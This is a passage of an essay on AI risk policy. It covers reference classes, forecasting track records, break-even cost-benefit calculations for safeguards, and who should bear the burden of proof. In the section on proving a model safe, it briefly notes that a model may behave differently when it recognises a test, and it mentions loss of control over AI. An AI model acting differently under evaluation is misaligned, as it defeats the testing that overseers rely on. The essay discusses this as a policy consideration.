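Experts' forecasts are spread across these comparisons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. Most of the remaining 30% was for lower ranks, such as that of credit cards. The scale measures the size of the impact, whether good or bad, so these figures aren't estimates of danger.

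Someone who can't choose between classes could weight them instead. If *w* is the weight on each class and *r* is its rate of catastrophe, the combined estimate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all the classes. To take an invented example, a forecaster might put 90% of the weight on a class with a rate of 1%, and 10% on a class with a rate of 20%. The combined estimate is then 0.9% plus 2%, or 2.9%. Most of the estimate can therefore come from a class that the forecaster thinks is probably the wrong one. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so the reference class problem remains in the choice of weights.

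### Adoption and catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor seem inconsistent about whether AI can be compared with past technologies. Their 2025 essay assumes that AI is similar enough to them for well-established patterns of adoption to apply, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. This assumption is nearly the same as premise 2. Yet they reject probabilities of AI catastrophe because they think no useful reference class exists. They say a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, like car insurers have, or a precise model, like poker players have, and that AI risk has neither.

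The best reply from critics of the base-rate argument is that how fast AI is adopted and whether it causes a catastrophe are separate questions. A carmaker can forecast next year's sales quite well without knowing whether the brakes on a new model will fail. Historians have studied the spread of many technologies through factories and offices, and they know a good deal about what delays it. Staff need training, workplaces need rearranging, and hospitals won't trust a tool until someone has tested it on patients. Those causes apply to AI as well, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

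Treating the two questions as separate removes the contradiction, but then a history of slow adoption is no reason to expect a low risk of catastrophe, except from harms that come through adoption, such as a hospital's reliance on a faulty diagnostic tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted the main part of this in 2026, when they conceded that slow adoption doesn't hold attackers back.

Kapoor and Narayanan do use history, though, to argue that defenders can keep up with attackers. They point out that automated tools, which anyone could download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders got more out of these tools than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. In effect, this makes the tools a reference class for AI risk, although nobody has calculated a rate from them. The comparison is fairly good for software, because AI-assisted bug-hunting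 builds on the same tools and leads to the same kind of patch. It is much less informative about biological risks, because a firm can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best to reach everyone who needs it. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on different defences against those risks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the record of software bugs is no evidence of how well those defences work.

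### How forecasts of AI have done

Researchers have scored several sets of AI forecasts, which gives some idea of how well people reason from past trends. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four concerned AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do.

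| AI result | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters also overestimated progress on green hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

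More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI specialists, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

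Some forecasters did better over shorter periods. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, which measures hacking skills and is the test most clearly relevant to misuse. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd traces many of his own errors to a choice between trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last or fall back to the old one. He often forecast something in between, and the faster trend continued. The reference class problem can therefore arise even within a single graph, because extrapolating from the past helps only if you already know which part of the past to use.

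Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economies change more slowly than the technology does, and it supports the comparison with electricity.

These scores don't settle how dangerous AI is. Benchmarks have new results every few months, so forecasters can quickly learn where their methods went wrong, but they get no such feedback on catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI progress therefore don't discredit their low estimates of AI risk, and forecasters who predicted that progress well haven't shown that they can predict disasters.

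### Choosing a class

People who disagree about AI can keep countering each other's reference classes with new ones indefinitely, which some forecasters call "reference class tennis". A few rules for choosing reference classes would at least make it harder to argue from bad ones.

A reference class should group things that share the cause of the outcome being predicted. Curriculum teams, for example, run late for similar reasons, so past teams' delays help predict a new team's. "New technologies" is a poor class for predicting mass harm because a spreadsheet and a synthetic virus have no relevant cause in common. The right comparison for AI therefore depends on the outcome. Electricity is a sensible guide to how fast offices will change, but explosives and computer worms are better guides to what criminals might do with AI.

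The class also needs enough cases, but each added requirement that they resemble AI makes it smaller. With three cases and no disasters, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance of disaster next time. Nearly all of that number comes from the rule's starting assumption rather than the cases.

People should set the rule for which technologies to compare with AI before they look at how those technologies turned out. A list of technologies that terrorists have used will look frightening, and a list of inventions in daily use will look safe. A fair list for misuse would include everything that could have let a small group kill thousands, such as industrial chlorine and crop-dusting aircraft, whether or not anyone tried.

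By these standards, premise 2 is reasonable for adoption, where there are a fair number of past cases and the causes of delay also apply to AI. For deliberate misuse, nobody in this debate has yet compiled a list of cases that meets them, so no base rate supports either the expectation that AI will prove ordinary or the expectation that it will prove catastrophic.

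## When a small chance of disaster justifies a safeguard

The base-rate argument still lacks a premise that weighs a safeguard's expected benefit against its cost.

### The break-even chance

Few safeguards remove a whole risk, so let *L* now be the whole loss from a disaster, *p* its chance, and *r* the share of the risk that a safeguard costing *C* removes. With the safeguard, the chance of disaster falls to *p*(1 − *r*), and society can expect to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L* as well as paying *C*. The safeguard is worth its cost if this total is less than *pL*, the expected loss without it. That condition simplifies to

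*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even chance, *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and a safeguard would remove 10% of the risk. Then *rL* is $1 trillion. A $1 billion reporting rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, while a $100 billion licensing regime needs a chance above 10%. At 1%, the rough figure that Laplace's rule gives after 100 technologies without a catastrophe, either safeguard has an expected benefit of $10 billion. That is ten times the cost of the reporting rule but a tenth of the cost of the licensing regime, so a 1% base rate supports the reporting rule and counts against licensing.

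Both safeguards are given the same *r* here, although licensing would probably prevent more disasters than reporting. Even with a higher *r*, licensing would have to remove the entire risk to break even at a 1% chance of disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. If cheaper measures had already removed half the risk, licensing could remove only the other half and would cost more than it saved.

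Estimating the cost of a safeguard, *C*, takes as much care as estimating its benefit. *C* has to cover the whole period in which the disaster might happen, because someone who compares a decade of risk with one year of costs will approve too many safeguards. It also has to include the value lost when useful products are delayed or never released, as well as spending on lawyers and paperwork.

The base-rate argument therefore can't justify rejecting safeguards in general. Its proponents have to apply it to each safeguard separately, because a 1% chance of disaster may be too low to justify one safeguard but high enough to justify another.

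### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't uninvent a technology.

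Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. If anyone could have built a bomb at home from sand, glass and a battery, cities might not have lasted long, and it would have been too late to add rules after the first few explosions.

A low chance per draw can add up over many draws. After 100 draws without a black ball, Laplace's rule gives about a 1% chance that the next ball is black, but about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 is.

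The urn doesn't give a value for *p*, though, and Bostrom leaves open whether it contains a black ball at all. Whether a ball is black also depends on the society that draws it. A home-made bomb would be less dangerous if the police could watch every kitchen. Bostrom considers such surveillance as a possible remedy, but it would restrict liberty enormously. So even a ruinous *L* isn't enough to determine which safeguards are worth having.

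### Losses without a clear bound

The choice of *L* matters most when the disaster is human extinction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) deals with lawsuits against particle accelerators, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. One of its calculations multiplies $5 million, a standard value for a human life, by the number of people alive, which was 6.8 billion in 2009. That makes *L* $34 quadrillion. At that value, the $100 billion licensing regime would pay for itself if the chance of disaster were about 0.003%. Counting future generations would lower the break-even chance further.

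The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some disasters the calculation may not give a finite answer. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, combines a claim about probabilities with a claim about the value of money.

Extreme outcomes are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency from experience. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a curve with fat tails, on which extreme outcomes are much more likely. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a thin-tailed curve and a fat-tailed curve that both give a 15% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by at least 4.5°C. The chance of warming by at least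 10°C is less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve.

The claim about money is that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. In one standard formula, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, and that value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls but the value of a dollar rises. If the distribution of outcomes has fat tails, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected benefit of protecting the future is infinite, and people today should apparently give up nearly everything for a little more protection.

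Weitzman didn't recommend that. He set a floor on consumption, below which everybody dies, and tied it to a figure for the value of civilisation. How much people should sacrifice then depends heavily on that figure, and nobody knows the right one. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing it. If it is worth 100 times, roughly the usual value of a single life, the same formula gives 33%.

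His critics attacked the assumptions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that the tail has to be very fat or people very averse to risk. He also pointed out that under the standard formula, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros, which is absurd. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, traced the obligation to spend nearly everything to the assumption that a starving person's last dollar has infinite value. He argued that this value should be very large, but that any ceiling on it removes the obligation.

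Weitzman had expected this reply. A ceiling replaces infinity with a large number, but that number depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling. Weitzman and Pindyck can both be right, since a fat tail doesn't require spending everything, and the calculation still doesn't determine how much to spend.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the dismal theorem doesn't include policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't justify a safeguard that wouldn't prevent it. If nothing can stop the worst outcomes, *r* is zero for those outcomes, and their size shouldn't affect which safeguard we choose.

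Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about six possible disasters that might compare with climate change, but he felt that none of them was nearly as critical. He judged each by how much people know about the limits of the damage. For example, astronomers have records of asteroid orbits and past collisions, and natural selection has already acted on countless genetic changes like those in modified crops. AI has neither a long record of similar systems nor an accepted theory that sets an upper limit on the harm, so by Weitzman's test it now looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

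### What Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) avoided infinities by counting only people alive today and valuing each life at about $10 million, as American regulators do. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to escape a 1% chance of death, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000.

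Spending can't remove all of the risk, so Jones made assumptions about how much it could remove. He started from a one-off 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

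| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The chance of extinction is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

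Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main assumptions at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. His model has a break-even chance too, at around 0.3% when the other assumptions match his main case, so a 0.1% risk is too small to justify any spending.

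Jones's 1% is a chance of human extinction, whereas the 1% from the record of past technologies covers catastrophes of any kind. He chose 1% as a cautious benchmark because the median estimate in a large survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Nobody knows how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones's figure of one half is the middle of a range from nothing to almost everything.

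His more modest conclusion depends less on these guesses. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. This supports funding research and defences, but it doesn't show that governments should restrict what AI companies release.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar result using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger. They calculated that people should still be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid the risk. But they assumed that this payment would remove the risk completely, which no real safeguard does.

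None of Jones's main results rely on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Shulman and Thornley think governments should avoid relying on it because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Slowing AI down would also mean giving up economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. He estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. For them, a 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should keep using the AI. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so they should stop at once.

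People value their lives more as they get richer, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to them. Under one common assumption, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra wealth falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. Jones found that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer.

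### Pascal's wager and fragile progress

Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI often reason as in Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is a good bet, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything finite the believer gives up. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that people use the same kind of calculation to argue that any tiny risk of a nightmare justifies large cuts in AI progress.

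The comparison to Pascal's wager is a fair objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses, and Nordhaus uses his asteroid example to make much the same point. But it fits poorly when the argument is for a reporting rule and the chance of disaster is 1%. American law requires flood insurance for many mortgaged homes with a 1% chance of flooding each year, and hardly anyone thinks of that as Pascal's wager. Jones's model also differs from the wager, because the optimal spending in it is zero when the risk is small enough.

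Evidence can sometimes show that the chance of a disaster is tiny. Physicists answered the fears about particle accelerators by pointing out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the stars at higher energies for billions of years. AI has no comparable record of safety, which makes a 1% chance of disaster hard to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the chance is 1%.

Hanson's other objection is about cost. He fears that a slowdown would permanently prevent much of the progress that its supporters often assume would only be delayed. He cites nuclear power, and believes regulation has blocked most of its potential for seventy years. If he is right, *C* should include the chance that a safeguard stops progress for good, multiplied by the value of the lost progress. If future AI is worth $100 trillion, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping it adds $10 billion to *C*, which cancels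 the whole expected benefit of the reporting rule.

But this calculation also relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so Hanson needs evidence for that chance as much as people worried about AI need evidence for theirs. A duty to report accidents seems unlikely to end AI research. A licensing regime could more plausibly do lasting damage, for example by keeping new firms out for decades.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

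Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid this calculation. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that forecasts of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a policy's effects are also uncertain, and that sometimes it is unclear whether the policy would help or harm. They want governments to choose robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

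However, people can use the break-even chance without agreeing on *p*. In the earlier example, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 5% should both support the reporting rule and oppose the licensing regime, because both estimates are above the rule's break-even chance of 0.1% and below the regime's 10%. The calculation can therefore help to find the robust policies that Narayanan and Kapoor want. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the reporting rule on cost grounds is acting as though the chance were below 0.1%, even if it declines to name a number.

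Some decision rules use no probabilities. One is minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If a government adopts the licensing regime and AI was never going to cause a disaster, it has wasted $100 billion. If it doesn't adopt the regime and AI was going to cause one, it has given up $1 trillion of expected protection to save $100 billion, a regret of $900 billion. Savage's rule therefore favours licensing, even though the expected benefit would be less than the cost if the chance of disaster were 1%. Leaving out probabilities can make policy more cautious, but the rule also gives an invented danger as much weight as a real one with the same losses.

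Robustness works best for policies that almost everyone can accept, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It is less helpful when a measure against one danger makes another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly released models could spread power more widely if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while preparing to change course. That choice is reasonable only if one thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, so the recommendation still depends on a rough probability estimate.

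### Risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat "speculative" risks as a separate category, meaning those where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. Their speculative risks include catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions.

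In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, argues that the risks of nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ only in degree. It points out that nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of that question.

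The AI Futures Project adds that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if "speculative risk" were a sensible category. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people thinking about Covid-19. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios because the world rarely changes that fast. The AI Futures Project compares the base-raters' mistake to treating an uncertain risk as no risk.

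Covid is a convenient example, as the AI Futures Project partly acknowledges by mentioning the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. It is also an odd example to use against base rates. Influenza pandemics had spread around the world in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so anyone who used past pandemics as the reference class had good reason to worry. People who dismissed the virus on base rates were wrong partly because they used ordinary months as their reference class rather than outbreaks of other new viruses.

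For a single decision, the break-even rule applies to speculative risks in the same way as to any others. Suppose someone is 80% sure that catastrophic misalignment is impossible, and thinks it has a 5% chance of happening if it is possible. Then *p* is 20% of 5%, or 1%, and the reporting rule is still worth adopting. Whether a risk is speculative matters more when deciding what to do first, because research may show whether a speculative risk is real before anyone has to pay for an expensive safeguard. Astronomers responded to YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it, and nobody launched a mission to deflect it.

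### Safeguards that add to the risk

Safeguards can also increase risk, in which case *r* in the break-even rule is negative. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would increase risk. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers could study the most capable systems closely. And if models refused to look for software flaws, defenders would lose a useful tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

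These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured them against the harm that restrictions might prevent. When a safeguard could either reduce or increase the risk, a sensible value for *r* is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. If a safeguard has a 60% chance of removing 10% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 10%, then *r* is 6% minus 4%, or 2%. In the $10 trillion example, with a 1% chance of disaster, the safeguard's expected benefit falls from $10 billion to $2 billion.

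If the safeguard is as likely to raise the risk by 10% as to lower it by 10%, *r* is zero, and no loss is large enough to justify the safeguard. If it is more likely to raise the risk by that amount than to lower it, a larger *L* strengthens the case against it. People who want strict controls because AI might cause extinction therefore need good evidence that those controls would reduce the risk.

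## Who should have to prove what

Often nobody has good evidence about whether a safeguard is needed or would work, so the result depends on who had to supply that evidence. Under Premise 3 of the base-rate argument, people who want special safeguards must supply it, because safeguards are costly.

### Three parts of a burden

The phrase "burden of proof" usually covers three things: who has to produce evidence, who loses if the evidence leaves the question open, and how strong the evidence must be. The third is called the standard of proof. An American who sues over a car crash has to show that the other driver was more likely than not at fault, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

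A law can require one side to supply the evidence and still let that side win by default, as American drug law did in 1938. The year before, a Tennessee company had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, sold it without checking whether it was safe, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by making manufacturers submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so a manufacturer could sell its drug if the agency ran out of time.

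In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Germany. She thought the evidence was thin, and she kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made manufacturers show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Manufacturers already had to produce evidence before that law, but it changed how much was enough and who lost when the evidence was inconclusive.

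Legislators can split the burden of proof for AI too. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), combines transparency for the most advanced AI systems with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. Developers would supply information, but during those three years unresolved questions would count against people who wanted stricter controls. Someone who accepts premise 3 can therefore still want developers to hand over their test results.

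### What a base rate can't assign

A base rate helps people decide what to believe, but not who should lose when the truth is hard to establish. Most people whom American prosecutors charge are convicted, so someone who knew nothing else about a case should bet on guilt, yet the prosecution still has to prove it. Most people who apply to work in schools are no danger to children, yet schools check every applicant's criminal record. Lawmakers chose both rules by considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. They regard jailing an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one, and a records check is a small burden compared with harm to a child.

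The base rate does affect how expensive a burden of proof is. Suppose it costs $1 million to test a product. If one product in 100 is dangerous, manufacturers spend $100 million on tests for every dangerous product they catch. If one in four is dangerous, they spend $4 million, and a testing rule is much easier to justify. Even the $100 million is worth spending if a single dangerous product would do $10 billion of damage.

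Either side can also use a base rate as evidence. A developer who has to show that a model is safe can cite the record of similar products, and a critic can cite their accidents.

The strength of Premise 4, that the evidence so far doesn't show AI to be different, also depends on how thoroughly people have looked for a difference. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of possessing some dangerous ability, and evaluators run a test that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the test catches the ability nine times in ten, but only to about 8% if it catches the ability one time in five. A rule that treats every model as safe until evaluators find a dangerous ability would treat both results alike.

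### The case for freedom by default

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict liberty. Nobody has to show that a new recipe or a new business is harmless before trying it, and a society that required this would try very little. Thierer, whose work on technology panics supports premise 1, applied the idea to technology in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that society should let people experiment with new technologies and business models, and deal with any problems later, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

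The argument for this default is practical as well as moral. People hurt by a product that regulators allowed can sue and complain publicly, but people who would have benefited from a product that regulators blocked rarely know it. Officials who fear blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. That probably overstates the law's effect, because fewer new drugs were also appearing in other countries, but some patients surely died waiting for new drugs.

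Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from liberty is that forecasts of AI catastrophe don't justify restricting anyone's freedom, because reasonable people can reject those forecasts. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view of public reason, which holds that governments should justify their most basic uses of power in terms that citizens with very different outlooks can accept. Rawls let governments appeal to science only where its conclusions weren't controversial.

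This argument would block some safeguards that pass a cost-benefit test, because the test depends on an estimate of the danger that some people may reasonably reject. The argument protects citizens from officials who act on whichever experts they happen to trust.

The argument is weaker when people bear a risk they did not choose. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that a powerful model is safe enough to release, and they may suffer if the developer is wrong. Mill himself allowed society to interfere with conduct that harms others. Applied strictly, the argument would also have protected leaded petrol from restriction for decades, since respectable scientists disputed the danger for most of that time.

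Optimists and pessimists might still agree that experts are divided and that nobody can yet rule out serious harm. This agreement could support a duty to disclose test results, though probably not a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor use the principle in roughly this way, since they favour transparency and audits and oppose licensing.

### The case for making developers show safety

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man who was struck by a barrel that fell from an upper window as he walked past a flour dealer's premises in Liverpool. He couldn't show what the dealer's workers had done wrong, because he hadn't seen inside the building. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the dealer to explain what had happened.

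AI developers are in a similar position to the dealer. They know what went into a model's training, can test it months before outsiders see it, and can study versions they never release. They also collect the profits, while strangers share the damage if a criminal uses the model or if it does something its developer didn't intend.

*Taking control* (2023) proposed that governments prohibit AI development above a certain level of computing power unless developers provide affirmative evidence of safety. Akash Wasil and colleagues worked out such a scheme in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator would list dangers and set the highest acceptable chance of each. The developer would have to show that its practices keep each chance below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of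 control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

Under this scheme, developers could offer three kinds of technical evidence. They could test how a model behaves, including under attack. They could study its internal workings to see whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Or they could use training methods that guarantee certain properties from the start. Regulators would also look at information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

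The proposal borrows from nuclear regulation, where numbers like these are easy to misread. *Taking control* describes an American rule as requiring that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people nearby. A footnote in *Affirmative safety* correctly explains that, for reactor accidents, the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks people already face, not the probability of an accident.

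The developer knows more about its product than the regulator does, which is a strong reason to make the developer produce evidence. It is a weaker reason to rule against the developer whenever the evidence is unclear, since a regulator could demand the test results and then judge them. The best argument for ruling against the developer in unclear cases is that it gives the company a strong incentive to investigate. A company that can sell its product while questions remain open can benefit from not investigating them.

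### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to supply the proof. Ordinary testing cannot come close to showing that a system's failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show this at 95% confidence, and the trials would have to resemble real use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Affirmative safety* concedes that the most advanced systems have few formal guarantees of safety, and that in 2024 research on models' internal workings had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

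Other industries use safety cases, which Feakins (2026) describes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) applied the method to AI catastrophes and noted that researchers had called for evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like. Developers have since written safety cases into their policies, but Feakins finds significant limitations in the alignment community's research on how to construct them.

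The difficulty depends on what the developer has to claim. The developer might argue that a model can't do a certain kind of damage, that the controls around the model would prevent the damage, or that the model is aligned and so wouldn't cause it in any setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has made a safety case based on alignment that covers every setting. It also notes that a firm that buys access to a model doesn't get the developer's controls with it, so a safety case built on those controls may not carry over to the firm's own product.

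If the law demanded proof of alignment today, it would in effect ban the most capable models. Anyone who wants that result should defend it as a ban. A less demanding rule could allow weaker models on evidence that they lack dangerous abilities, and ask the harder questions only about models that have them.

If nobody can prove a model safe, critics may find it just as hard to prove it dangerous before an accident. Whichever side has to prove something that can't be proved will lose the dispute, so the difficulty of proving safety isn't by itself a reason to put the burden of proof on critics.

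### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to settle such questions in advance, but its versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments shouldn't use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This doesn't oblige anybody to act, and people who make the base-rate argument can accept it as long as they aren't demanding certainty.

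In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners adopted a much stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponent should bear the burden of proof, and people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, but he objects that the strong one forbids everything, including regulation. A ban on an insecticide may protect wildlife but let malaria spread. Requiring a licence for an AI model might keep it from criminals, but also from hospitals that need help finding flaws in their software. Granting the licence and refusing it both threaten harm, so a principle that forbids threats of harm rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because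 they notice some risks much more readily than others. Someone who has just read about a cyberattack thinks about the attackers and forgets the software flaws that hospitals won't find without the model.

Supporters can rescue the strong version by narrowing it. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Others would apply the principle only to catastrophes. Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost. But this narrower principle no longer assigns the burden of proof automatically, because somebody has to compare the dangers on each side. AI may help prevent catastrophes, such as pandemics, as well as cause them.

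### How strong the evidence should be

In *Burden of Proof*, a 2012 article, the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked how strong evidence should have to be before the law holds someone liable. He argued that lawmakers should look at how the standard changes people's behaviour, whereas courts usually ask how likely it is that the defendant did wrong. A low standard catches more wrongdoers and so deters more harmful acts. It also punishes more innocent people by mistake, which leads some people to give up useful, harmless projects rather than risk a penalty.

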